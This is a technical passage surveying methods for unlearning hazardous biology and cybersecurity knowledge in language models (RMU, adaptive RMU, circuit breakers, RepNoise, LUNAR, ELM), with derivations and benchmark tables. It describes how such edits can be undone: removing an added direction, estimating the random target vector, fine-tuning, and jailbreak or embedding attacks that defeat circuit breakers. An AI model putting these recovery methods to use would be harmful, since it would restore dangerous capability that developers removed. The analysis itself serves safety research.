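Before training, the developer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the hidden state and rescales the resulting vector to length 1. This vector $u$ stays fixed throughout training, and a constant $c$ sets the length of the target. For a hazardous passage $x_f$ with $L_f$ tokens and a harmless passage $x_r$ with $L_r$ tokens, the two losses are

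$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\big\|_2^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ are the hidden states of the edited and original models for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Every token in a hazardous passage has the same target, so "virus" and "the" should end up with the same hidden state. The retain loss keeps the hidden states on harmless text close to the original model's.

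Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\mathcal{L}_r$, alternating between biology and cybersecurity. It changes only the MLP blocks of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, because Li and colleagues believe these blocks encode the model's knowledge. They searched over layers and chose layer 7 for Zephyr 7B and Mixtral 8x7B and layer 15 for Yi 34B. They set $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two, and $\alpha$ to between 350 and 1,600. In Yi, the hidden states on hazardous text grew sharply in length after about 200 steps. Hidden states on harmless biology and programming text, which the loss never used, kept roughly their original length.

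| Before → after RMU | WMDP biology, % | WMDP cybersecurity, % | MMLU, all subjects, % | MMLU virology, % | MMLU computer security, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

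MT-Bench is a conversation test graded by GPT-4. In 2024, RMU's results were far ahead of the alternatives. SCRUB, the best of the three other methods on the biology questions, lowered Zephyr's accuracy only to 43.8% and reduced its MMLU accuracy by 6.9 points. RMU became the standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compares its own method with RMU on Zephyr 7B and reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

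Accuracy fell only slightly on MMLU as a whole but fell sharply on subjects close to the forgotten material. Zephyr and Yi dropped to about chance on virology, although MMLU's virology questions are introductory. The retain set explains much of this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and programming text for it, but RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text, so they used Wikipedia instead. As a result, nothing in training distinguished ordinary from dangerous virology.

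Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had withheld from the public benchmark as too sensitive. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU, so the effect extends to more dangerous material than the benchmark contains.

### Why one fixed scale fails at some layers

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applied RMU to Zephyr 7B at every layer from 3 to 31, with $c$ fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and did little at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, hidden states on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they started out longer than 6.5 and kept their length, and the forget loss did not converge.

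A little algebra suggests why. Write the hidden state as $h = a\,u + r$, where $r$ is the part perpendicular to $u$. Because $u$ is random, $r$ contains nearly everything the state encodes about the text. The forget loss for one token is then

$$\|h - c\,u\|^2 = (a - c)^2 + \|r\|^2$$

If $a$ is about 0, $r$ has length 3 and $c = 6.5$, the loss is $42.25 + 9 = 51.25$. Adding the vector $6.5u$ to the state removes the first term, which is 82% of the loss. If $r$ instead has length 30, the loss is $42.25 + 900$, and adding $6.5u$ removes only 4% of it. To lower it further, the three MLP blocks would have to cancel what all the earlier layers added to the hidden state, which is much harder to do without disturbing harmless text.

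Dang and colleagues' remedy, adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to the original hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|M_{\text{updated}}(x) - \beta\,\|M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|\,u\Big\|_2^2$$

They used $\beta = 5$, so for a state of length $n$ the loss starts at about $25n^2 + n^2$. Adding the target vector therefore removes 96% of the loss at any layer. The developer still has to tune $\beta$ by hand, but no longer has to search for $c$ separately at each layer.

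At layer 7 of Zephyr, accuracy on the biology questions was 23.7% with adaptive RMU and 28.8% with RMU. On cybersecurity, the scores were 26.5% and 28.8%. On MMLU, they were 55.0% and 56.8%, compared with 58.1% for the original model. Adaptive RMU's advantage in unlearning was larger in layers 11 to 31, where it lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity. Its 23.7% on biology at layer 7 is within sampling error of guessing, but this is not obviously better than 28.8%, because some of the questions test harmless knowledge.

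The algebra also shows a weakness that adaptive scaling does not fix. Removing the original content $r$ lowers the loss by at most $\|r\|^2$, however large $c$ is. A longer target increases only the gain from adding $u$. The cosine similarity between the hidden states and $u$ can be close to 1 even if $r$ is untouched. If $r$ has length 3 and the component along $u$ reaches $c = 30$, the cosine is 0.995. Dang and colleagues found that this similarity approaches 1 as $c$ grows, and they took this as better alignment with the target.

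Adding a long vector can still disable the model. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have trouble processing hidden states of unusual length. Models like Zephyr rescale each hidden state to a standard length before every block. If training has added a vector five times as long as the original state, rescaling shrinks the original state to about a fifth of its usual size, so the next block can barely use its content.

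### Orthogonal states

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their purpose is broader than forgetting a subject: the model's computation should break down whenever it starts to write harmful text. Their training method, representation rerouting, sets no fixed target. It penalizes similarity to the original model's hidden states on harmful text, in effect

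$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \cos(M_{\text{updated}}(x),\, M_{\text{frozen}}(x))\big)\Big]$$

A second term keeps the states on harmless text close to the originals. The forget term reaches zero when the new state is orthogonal to the old one. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to a given vector, so the model can meet this condition in many ways.

Zou and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 8B Instruct the start of a harmful answer to continue, and comparing its hidden states with the original model's. The states changed as intended, but they also often became much longer, even though the loss does not depend on their length. Adding a long vector $w$ perpendicular to the original state $h$ would explain this, because it lowers the cosine between $h$ and the new state $h + w$ while keeping $h$ as part of the sum. If $w$ is ten times as long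 as $h$, the cosine is about 0.1.

Exact orthogonality would not guarantee erasure either. Take a hidden state with two coordinates and replace $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(-x_2, x_1)$. Each new state is orthogonal to the old one, so the loss is zero, but no information is lost, and a new probe could read everything the old one could. The original later layers would misread the new state, which is enough to stop harmful output until someone retrains them or finds an input that avoids the change. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models after a few simple changes to an attack that directly optimizes the input's embedding vectors.

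### Gaussian noise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati et al., 2024) introduces RepNoise, a method meant to make it harder for an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights to fine-tune it on harmful data. The method is designed to do this by reducing the mutual information between the hidden states and the harmful text. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such defenses, its training objective has three parts. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes the hidden states of harmful text toward random noise. The training covers the layers one by one so that the suppression reaches the full depth of the network.

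RMU gives all hazardous tokens the same target vector, while RepNoise matches a distribution, so the hidden states can differ from one another. Hidden states carry no information about the text only if every text produces the same distribution of states. A deterministic network computes exactly one state per text, so training can only make the states look like noise when they are pooled over many texts. Such noise could still hold the text in encrypted form, so Gaussian-looking hidden states are compatible with both complete erasure and complete preservation of the information.

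*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with RepNoise and RMU on WMDP. On Zephyr 7B, RepNoise lowered biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7%, about as far as RMU did. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy only from 44.3% to 37.7%, while RMU lowered it to 27.3%. RepNoise also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 53.3%. On Llama 3 8B, RepNoise lowered biology accuracy from 71.2% to 54.7%. RMU lowered it to 49.4% but also lowered MMLU accuracy by 22 points. Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise to withstand harmful fine-tuning, which WMDP accuracy right after training does not measure.

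### Direction without length

In May 2026, Atil and colleagues replaced both of RMU's squared distances with cosines:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in x_f}\big(1 - \cos(M_{\text{updated}}(t),\, c\,u)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in x_r}\big(1 - \cos(M_{\text{updated}}(t),\, M_{\text{frozen}}(t))\big)\Big]$$

They reason that the direction of a hidden state matters more than its length, both for forgetting and for retaining. The constant $c$ still appears in their formula but has no effect, because a cosine does not depend on length, so there is no need to choose a scale for each layer. The hidden states can still grow, since adding a long multiple of $u$ is an easy way to turn a state toward $u$.

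They also changed how $\alpha$, the weight of the retain loss, is set. The best value varied widely between models and datasets, so they adjusted it during training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts a setting toward values that have given better results. Their combined score is the same as for toxicity, but with the toxicity rate replaced by WMDP accuracy, rescaled in the same way as MMLU accuracy. A model that guesses on WMDP and gets 60% on MMLU would score 0.47.

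| Combined score on dangerous knowledge | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine loss, learned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The new method is best on three of the four models, though the gain on Qwen is small. The two zeros matter more than these gains, because a zero means that MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The new method destroyed Llama's general knowledge, and adaptive RMU destroyed Mistral's. Atil and colleagues do not explain the collapse on Llama, but one possible cause is the rule for $\alpha$. They describe it as moving $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the total loss $\mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\mathcal{L}_r$. Since $\mathcal{L}_r$ is never negative, lowering $\alpha$ always lowers this total,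 but it weakens the protection of general knowledge.

In the table, RMU's score on Llama, Qwen and Olmo was within 0.01 of the original model's. RMU depends heavily on settings tuned for each model, so its early success on Zephyr is weak evidence of how well it works on newer models. Atil and colleagues changed the loss and the treatment of $\alpha$ together, so their results do not show which change helped. They did not test whether the knowledge could be recovered.

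### Scrambled states and missing knowledge

When someone asks about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist, a model that never read about her has ordinary hidden states. They represent a question about an unfamiliar writer, and the model answers with a fluent guess such as "romance". A model trained with RMU has hidden states several times their usual length, pointing in a direction that the developer drew at random. Training on other text would not produce such states. The RMU model therefore meets only the weaker definition of forgetting, that it can no longer produce the material.

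The difference shows first in the text. When *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* asked Zephyr after RMU for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, it wrote "The" twice, followed by blank lines. Dang and colleagues' analysis explains why the output is so empty. If the hidden state on hazardous text is $c\,u$ plus a small error $\epsilon$, the scores for the next token are approximately

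$$W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon$$

where $g$ stands for all the layers after $\ell$ and $J$ for its derivative at $c\,u$. The first term is the same for every hazardous question, so the answer hardly depends on what someone asked. On a multiple-choice exam, such a model would pick nearly the same letter every time and get about a quarter of the questions right.

Dang and colleagues also argue that a larger $c$ makes the scores more random, but this does not follow from the formula, whose first term is constant because $u$ stays fixed. Their measurements do support a loss of confidence. They generated 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions, and the highest score among all tokens was typically lower after RMU than before. MT-Bench barely detects these effects because its conversations rarely involve pathogens or exploits. Gandikota and colleagues, who measured fluency on the hazardous prompts,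 criticize RMU for having no clear behavioral target.

Scrambling also reveals what the developer removed. Someone with the weights can run any text through the model and measure the length of the hidden states at each layer. In Zephyr after RMU, this length jumps at the start of layer 8 on hazardous prompts, so the jump shows which subjects the developer targeted. Zou and colleagues likewise report that they can detect from the hidden states when a circuit breaker has activated. A company that hosts its model can use this signal as an alarm. For someone whose personal data was deleted, the signal is a leak, like the extreme membership scores after PARS. People without the weights can get the same hint from the model's gibberish output.

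Knowledge is easier to recover if training only hid the original content than if it replaced it. If every hazardous token had the state $c\,u$, no information about the question would get past layer 7. In the forum post, removing a single direction per subject restored about 71% of the accuracy RMU had removed in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, so the hidden states still contained much of the original content along with the added vector. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a later forum post, also reports a substantial rise in biology accuracy from the same kind of edit. Generative probes recover more hazardous content from RMU than its multiple-choice score suggests.

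The first post found the direction by comparing the edited model with the original. An attacker without the original could probably estimate it by averaging the edited model's hidden states over many hazardous passages, because the added vector is the same in all of them. RMU also makes $u$ easier to guess by drawing only positive coordinates, which gives $u$ a cosine of about 0.87 with the all-ones vector in a model with thousands of dimensions.

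The part that did not come back may reflect a deeper change. RMU's code trains only the weights that determine what each MLP neuron writes into the hidden state, not the weights that determine when it fires. The forum post's hypothesis is that neurons that used to contribute knowledge on hazardous text still fire there but now write the random vector instead. Preliminary tests of this were inconclusive.

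Li and colleagues give only narrow evidence that RMU is robust. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack got past the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, it produced only gibberish on one prompt from each subject, even after the full 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computation. According to Dang and colleagues, the search fails because the hidden state at layer $\ell$ no longer changes with the prompt, so the gradient guiding the search is close to zero. This blocks one method of attack, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

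Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models, where the provider can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers and users see only the output. Outside that setting, they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral 7B on the cybersecurity forget set, and its accuracy on the WMDP questions recovered. In a comment on the forum post, one of RMU's developers wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning and suggested that "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

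## Matching a model that does not know the subject

RMU gives hazardous text hidden states that ordinary training would not produce. Other methods take their target from a model that lacks the knowledge, or from a substitute for one. The edited model should then treat the forgotten subject like one it was never trained on.

### What the ideal target guarantees

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, expressed the value of the ideal target as an inequality. Let $D_f$ be the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set and $f$ the outputs that the edited model gives to a fixed list of queries. Then

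$$I(D_f; f) \le \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(f \mid D_f, D_r)\,\|\,p_0(f \mid D_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of outputs from a model trained on both the forget and retain sets and then edited, and $p_0$ is the distribution for a reference model trained only on the retain set. The outputs vary from run to run because training and editing involve random choices.

The mutual information on the left is the average divergence between the output distribution for one particular forget set and the output distribution averaged over all possible forget sets. The averaged distribution minimizes this divergence among distributions that don't depend on the forget set, so replacing it with $p_0$ cannot decrease the divergence. If the edited model's outputs follow the same distribution as the reference model's, the right side is zero and the outputs carry no information about the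 forget set. The proof doesn't require $f$ to be an output, so it also holds for the hidden states at any layer.

Developers can rarely afford to train the reference model, and for a broad subject it is unclear what to leave out of the training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, though the model may still predict them correctly because it learned the same thing from other examples. The paper reserves "unlearning" for making the model no better at those examples than one that never trained on any instance of the concept. If a corpus contains 10,000 papers about a virus and a developer deletes 100 of them, retraining produces a model that matches the goal of untraining, but unlearning the virus would require finding all 10,000.

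Reordering the coordinates of every hidden state in a network doesn't change its outputs if the weights are adjusted to match. Two networks that started from different random weights may therefore represent the same facts in different coordinates, so training one to match the other's hidden states coordinate by coordinate makes little sense. It makes more sense when both started from the same pretrained weights, as a TOFU retain model and the model trained on all the authors do.

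### Calculating where retraining would end

Golatkar and colleagues worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain, but they used the retrained network only for comparison. Their method calculates what the retrained network's weights would be. They pretrained two networks, All-CNN and ResNet-18, on 100 classes, fine-tuned them on 500 images from five other classes, and then tried to remove the influence of 25 images of one class.

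Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so they treated the network's outputs as a linear function of $w$, the change in the weights since pretraining. For a linear model with squared error, the weights that training on the retained images alone would have reached are

$$w_r = w - P J_f^\top M\,\big(e_f - \Theta_{fr}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}e_r\big)$$

- $J_f$ and $J_r$ hold the gradients of the outputs on the forgotten and the retained images, and $\Theta_{ab} = J_a J_b^\top$ measures how much fitting one group changes the outputs on the other.
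- $e_f$ and $e_r$ are the differences between the labels and the pretrained network's outputs.
- The bracket is the gap between the forgotten images' labels and what a model trained only on the retained images would predict for them.
- $M = (\Theta_{ff} - \Theta_{fr}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf})^{-1}$ sets the size of the step, and $P = I - J_r^\top\Theta_{rr}^{-1}J_r$ removes any part of it that would change the outputs on retained images.

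Suppose a model with two weights, both starting at 0, predicts $w \cdot x$. The retained example is $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1, and the forgotten example is $x = (1, 1)$ with label 3. Training on both gives $w = (1, 2)$. Training on the retained example alone gives $(1, 0)$, which predicts 1 for the forgotten example, so the bracket is $3 - 1 = 2$. $M$ is 1, and $P$ reduces the forgotten example's gradient to $(0, 1)$. The formula therefore subtracts $(0, 2)$ from $(1, 2)$ and gives $(1, 0)$. The published formula has plus signs instead of both minus signs and would give $(1, 6)$.

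The linear approximation is not exact, so Golatkar and colleagues also add random noise to the weights, mostly in directions that matter little for the retained images. As they moved the weights along the calculated shift, the outputs on the forgotten images came closer to the retrained network's and were closest at the end. A membership attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data, did about as well on the edited network as on the retrained one. An earlier method that used only noise caused many more errors on the other images when it matched this forgetting. The comparison covers only the final outputs, so it does not show whether the earlier layers resemble the retrained network's.

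The method does not scale to language models, as Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge. $\Theta_{rr}$ has one row and one column for each pair of a retained example and a class. For 475 images and five classes, it has 2,375 rows and about 5.6 million entries. For a million retained tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, it would have about $10^{21}$ entries.

### Matching the ideal model's outputs

A stricter experiment is to build the ideal reference model and train another model to imitate it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the divergence between the two models' probabilities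 was close to zero.

Next they fine-tuned the models on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the most successful attack at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did, although their outputs had been nearly identical. A randomly initialized network trained on the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference comes from the bilingual model's starting weights. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but retain addition and subtraction.

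The experiment matched only outputs, so the hidden states could still differ. Training toward the English-only model's hidden states as well would constrain more of the computation, at least if the two models used comparable coordinates. But even identical hidden states on a set of Korean texts would show only what the weights currently compute on those texts, not how quickly further training could restore the old computation.

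### An incompetent teacher

A cheap substitute for the ideal model is one that knows nothing at all. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, train the edited model, the student, on the outputs of two teachers. The competent teacher $T_s$ is the original model, and the incompetent teacher $T_d$ is a network with random weights. For an input $x$, with $l_u = 1$ if it belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, the loss is

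$$\mathcal{L}(x, l_u) = (1 - l_u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l_u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The student $S$ starts as a copy of the original model. In the main experiment, it trained for one pass over the forgotten images and 30% of the retained ones.

The images came from 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, and the task was to forget one subclass. The results for ResNet-18 show why a low score is the wrong goal:

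| Forgotten subclass | Measure on the forgotten images | Original | Retrained without them | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets (class: vehicles) | Accuracy, % | 82 | 3 | 2 |
| Rockets (class: vehicles) | Membership attack | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Babies (class: people) | Accuracy, % | 93 | 82 | 77 |
| Babies (class: people) | Membership attack | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The retrained model still recognizes babies as people because it has seen men, women, boys and girls. The student comes close to the retrained model's accuracy in both cases, but copying the random teacher can't explain the result for babies. That teacher gives each of the 20 classes a probability of about 5%, so a student that copied it perfectly would be right about 5% of the time. The short training and the other pictures of people probably kept the student's accuracy high.

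The membership attack's scores are further from the retrained model's, and Chundawat and colleagues count lower scores as better. But they also warn about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In their example, a model that should forget Boeing aircraft always calls them animals or vegetables. It has only learned to be wrong about them, and it must still recognize them to do so. By the same reasoning, an attack score of 0.00 where a retrained model gets 0.52 makes the forgotten images stand out.

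A partly trained teacher should be closer to the ideal. When Chundawat and colleagues trained the teacher for one pass over half of the retained images, the student's divergence from the retrained model fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains a teacher on a support set until it reaches a chosen accuracy, to protect examples close to the forgotten ones. Its results changed little when the chosen accuracy varied between 30% and 99%, so a moderately trained teacher was enough.

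In later tests of random teachers, forgetting at the output did not extend to the rest of the network. *RULER* (2026) adapted the method to tabular data. The edited model passed the output tests at every forget set size, but when the forget set was 1% of the data, a measure computed from the model's representations showed that the edit had moved the forgotten records further from the retained ones than four other methods did. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a relearning attack raised accuracy on ten forgotten image classes from 0–18% after unlearning to 70–98%.

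An untrained language model is a poor teacher for unlearning because it gives nearly the same probability to every token. A student that copied it on text about viruses would lose its grammar there, along with its knowledge of viruses. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that Max Entropy, an objective that pushes the output toward equal probabilities, failed to keep models fluent in preliminary tests. A better teacher would lack knowledge of one subject but be competent otherwise.

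### Redirecting states toward a refusal

Language models already decline some questions, and Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use the hidden states behind those refusals as the target. They collect reference prompts that the model declines to answer. Some are harmful requests, and others are questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. Let $a(x)$ be the output of the MLP block at a chosen layer for input $x$, and $a^{\text{ref}}(x)$ its value in the original model. The unlearning vector is the difference between two averages:

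$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

Training moves the forget set's activations by this vector and holds the retain set's in place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|a(x) - a^{\text{ref}}(x) - c\,r\big\|_2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|a(x) - a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Shen and colleagues set $c$ to 1. *TULIP* (2026), a later unlearning paper, restates the loss with $c$ as an adjustable setting.

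The basic version changes only the matrix through which the MLP block writes into the hidden state. With its inputs fixed, finding the new matrix is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, but Shen and colleagues use gradient descent because it takes less computation. To choose the layer, they add the vector at each candidate layer and compare the model's responses with two sets of sentences. They look for responses that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and don't cite harm or danger.

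Their main test, PISTOL, asks about contracts between invented companies. The deviation score combines word overlap with the correct answers on the forget and retain sets, and is 0 when a model gets no words right on the first and every word right on the second:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

| Deviation score (lower is better) | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
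|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL: retrained without the forget set | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| PISTOL: NPO | 39.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| PISTOL: DPO | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| PISTOL: LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| TOFU: retrained without the forget set | 31.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| TOFU: LUNAR | 14.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 |

LUNAR scores better than the retrained models, so the metric does not measure closeness to a model that does not know the subject. Shen and colleagues write that a retrained model openly says it cannot respond, but their example contradicts this. Asked for the date of a contract signed on 06-02-1998, the retrained Llama 2 answered 05-09-2002, while LUNAR said it could not determine the date. LUNAR's answer is better for a company deleting a customer's records, but it is also evidence that the contract was once in the data, unless the model gives the same reply about contracts it never saw.

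The shift also does little to remove information. If training reached its target exactly, the MLP output for every forgotten question would be its old output plus the same vector. The average output would then match the average for declined questions, but the differences between contracts would remain, and a new linear probe could read them after adjusting its constant. The rest of the hidden state at that layer, which comes from the attention block and earlier layers, would not change.

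Shen and colleagues tested whether someone could undo the shift in Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2. Subtracting the vector restored almost nothing, with a word overlap of 0.00 for Llama 2 and Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen2. They suggest that training doesn't reach the exact target and that small errors are enough to corrupt a precise fact. Skipping the edited layers gave an overlap between 0.12 and 0.15, rounding the weights to 4 bits gave at most 0.17, and paraphrasing the questions gave less than 0.04. All these attacks were scored on the model's written output. None trains a probe on the hidden states or fine-tunes the model, so they don't test whether the hidden states still contain the information after a constant shift.

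### A target from novice and expert prompts

Gandikota and colleagues build their substitute out of two prompts and the original model. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), puts a sentence in front of each hazardous text. One version, $c_-$, attributes the text to an expert in bioweapons, and the other, $c_+$, to a novice. A language model gives a text different probabilities after different openings, so Bayes' rule turns the model into a classifier of who wrote it:

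$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last factor is the same for every text, so it drops out when probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. ELM multiplies the original model's probability for a text by the novice-to-expert ratio, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the edit. Text that sounds like an expert becomes less probable and text that sounds like a novice more so. Applied to one token at a time, this gives

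$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose only two tokens can come next. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the novice prompt gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the expert prompt gives 0.8 and 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the first token gets $0.6 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.15$ and the second gets $0.4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1.6$. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, yields about 0.09 and 0.91. The target is further from the expert than the novice prompt itself, which gave the first token 0.2. It would equal the novice's distribution only if the original model had answered exactly like the expert.

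In log form, the formula adds $\eta(\log P_+ - \log P_-)$ to the original model's scores, where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the novice and expert probabilities. The novice direction that preceded RMU is constructed the same way, but it acts on hidden states instead of output probabilities.

The experiments used $\eta = 500$ because lower values had weaker effects. With this exponent, the formula taken literally behaves very differently from the worked example. If two tokens are equally probable in the original model and one has a novice-to-expert ratio 1% higher, the target makes that token $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times as probable as the other. The target puts almost all its probability on the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio, even if that token was unlikely in the original model.

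Three losses train the edited model $P_{\theta^*}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X), P^{\text{erased}}(X)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X), P(X)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{<t}),\, P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

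CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the edited model reproduces the target probabilities. The first two losses use existing text. For the third, the original model continues a hazardous prompt $X_p$ under the modified probabilities, and the edited model trains on that continuation. This training teaches the edited model to keep writing sentences after such a prompt. Gandikota and colleagues also insert a stock remark that the subject is harmful and that changing the topic would be more fun.

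Training changes the model only through low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. In Zephyr 7B, the adapters have rank 4 and sit in layers 4 to 7. Earlier research had placed factual knowledge in early and middle layers, and a search over layer ranges also favored early ones. When Gandikota and colleagues trained these weights without the rank limit, biology accuracy fell to 25.4%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 45.2%.

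ELM is therefore an output-level objective, although its target comes from the model's own judgment. The loss has no term for hidden states. Gradients pass back from the output to layers 4 to 7, where training can change the hidden states in any way that produces the target probabilities.

### What ELM achieved

Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by reverse perplexity. The edited model answers hazardous questions, and a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores how predictable its answers are. Lower scores mean more ordinary text.

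| Original → ELM | WMDP biology, % | WMDP cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | Reverse perplexity | RMU's reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 6.0 → 10.9 | 24.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 10.5 → 15.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 3.6 → 7.4 | 3.0 |
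| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 3.2 → 4.8 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 4.8 | – |

ELM forgets consistently across six models, but RMU does not. On Zephyr the two methods forget about equally well, and RMU's MMLU accuracy is slightly higher, at 57.5%. On the two Llama 3 8B models, RMU removed much less biology knowledge than ELM, leaving the Instruct version with 46.2% accuracy on biology questions. That comparison is not quite fair to RMU, because Gandikota and colleagues used the same RMU target length, 6.5, in every run.

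ELM's advantage in fluency is clear on Zephyr and Mistral. But on the Llama models, RMU has the lower perplexity, probably because it removed less knowledge, so the models could still write normally about biology. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish a sensible answer from a fluent change of subject.

Removing parts of the method on Zephyr shows where the results come from:

| Zephyr 7B | WMDP biology, % | WMDP cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | Reverse perplexity |
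|---|---|---|---|---|
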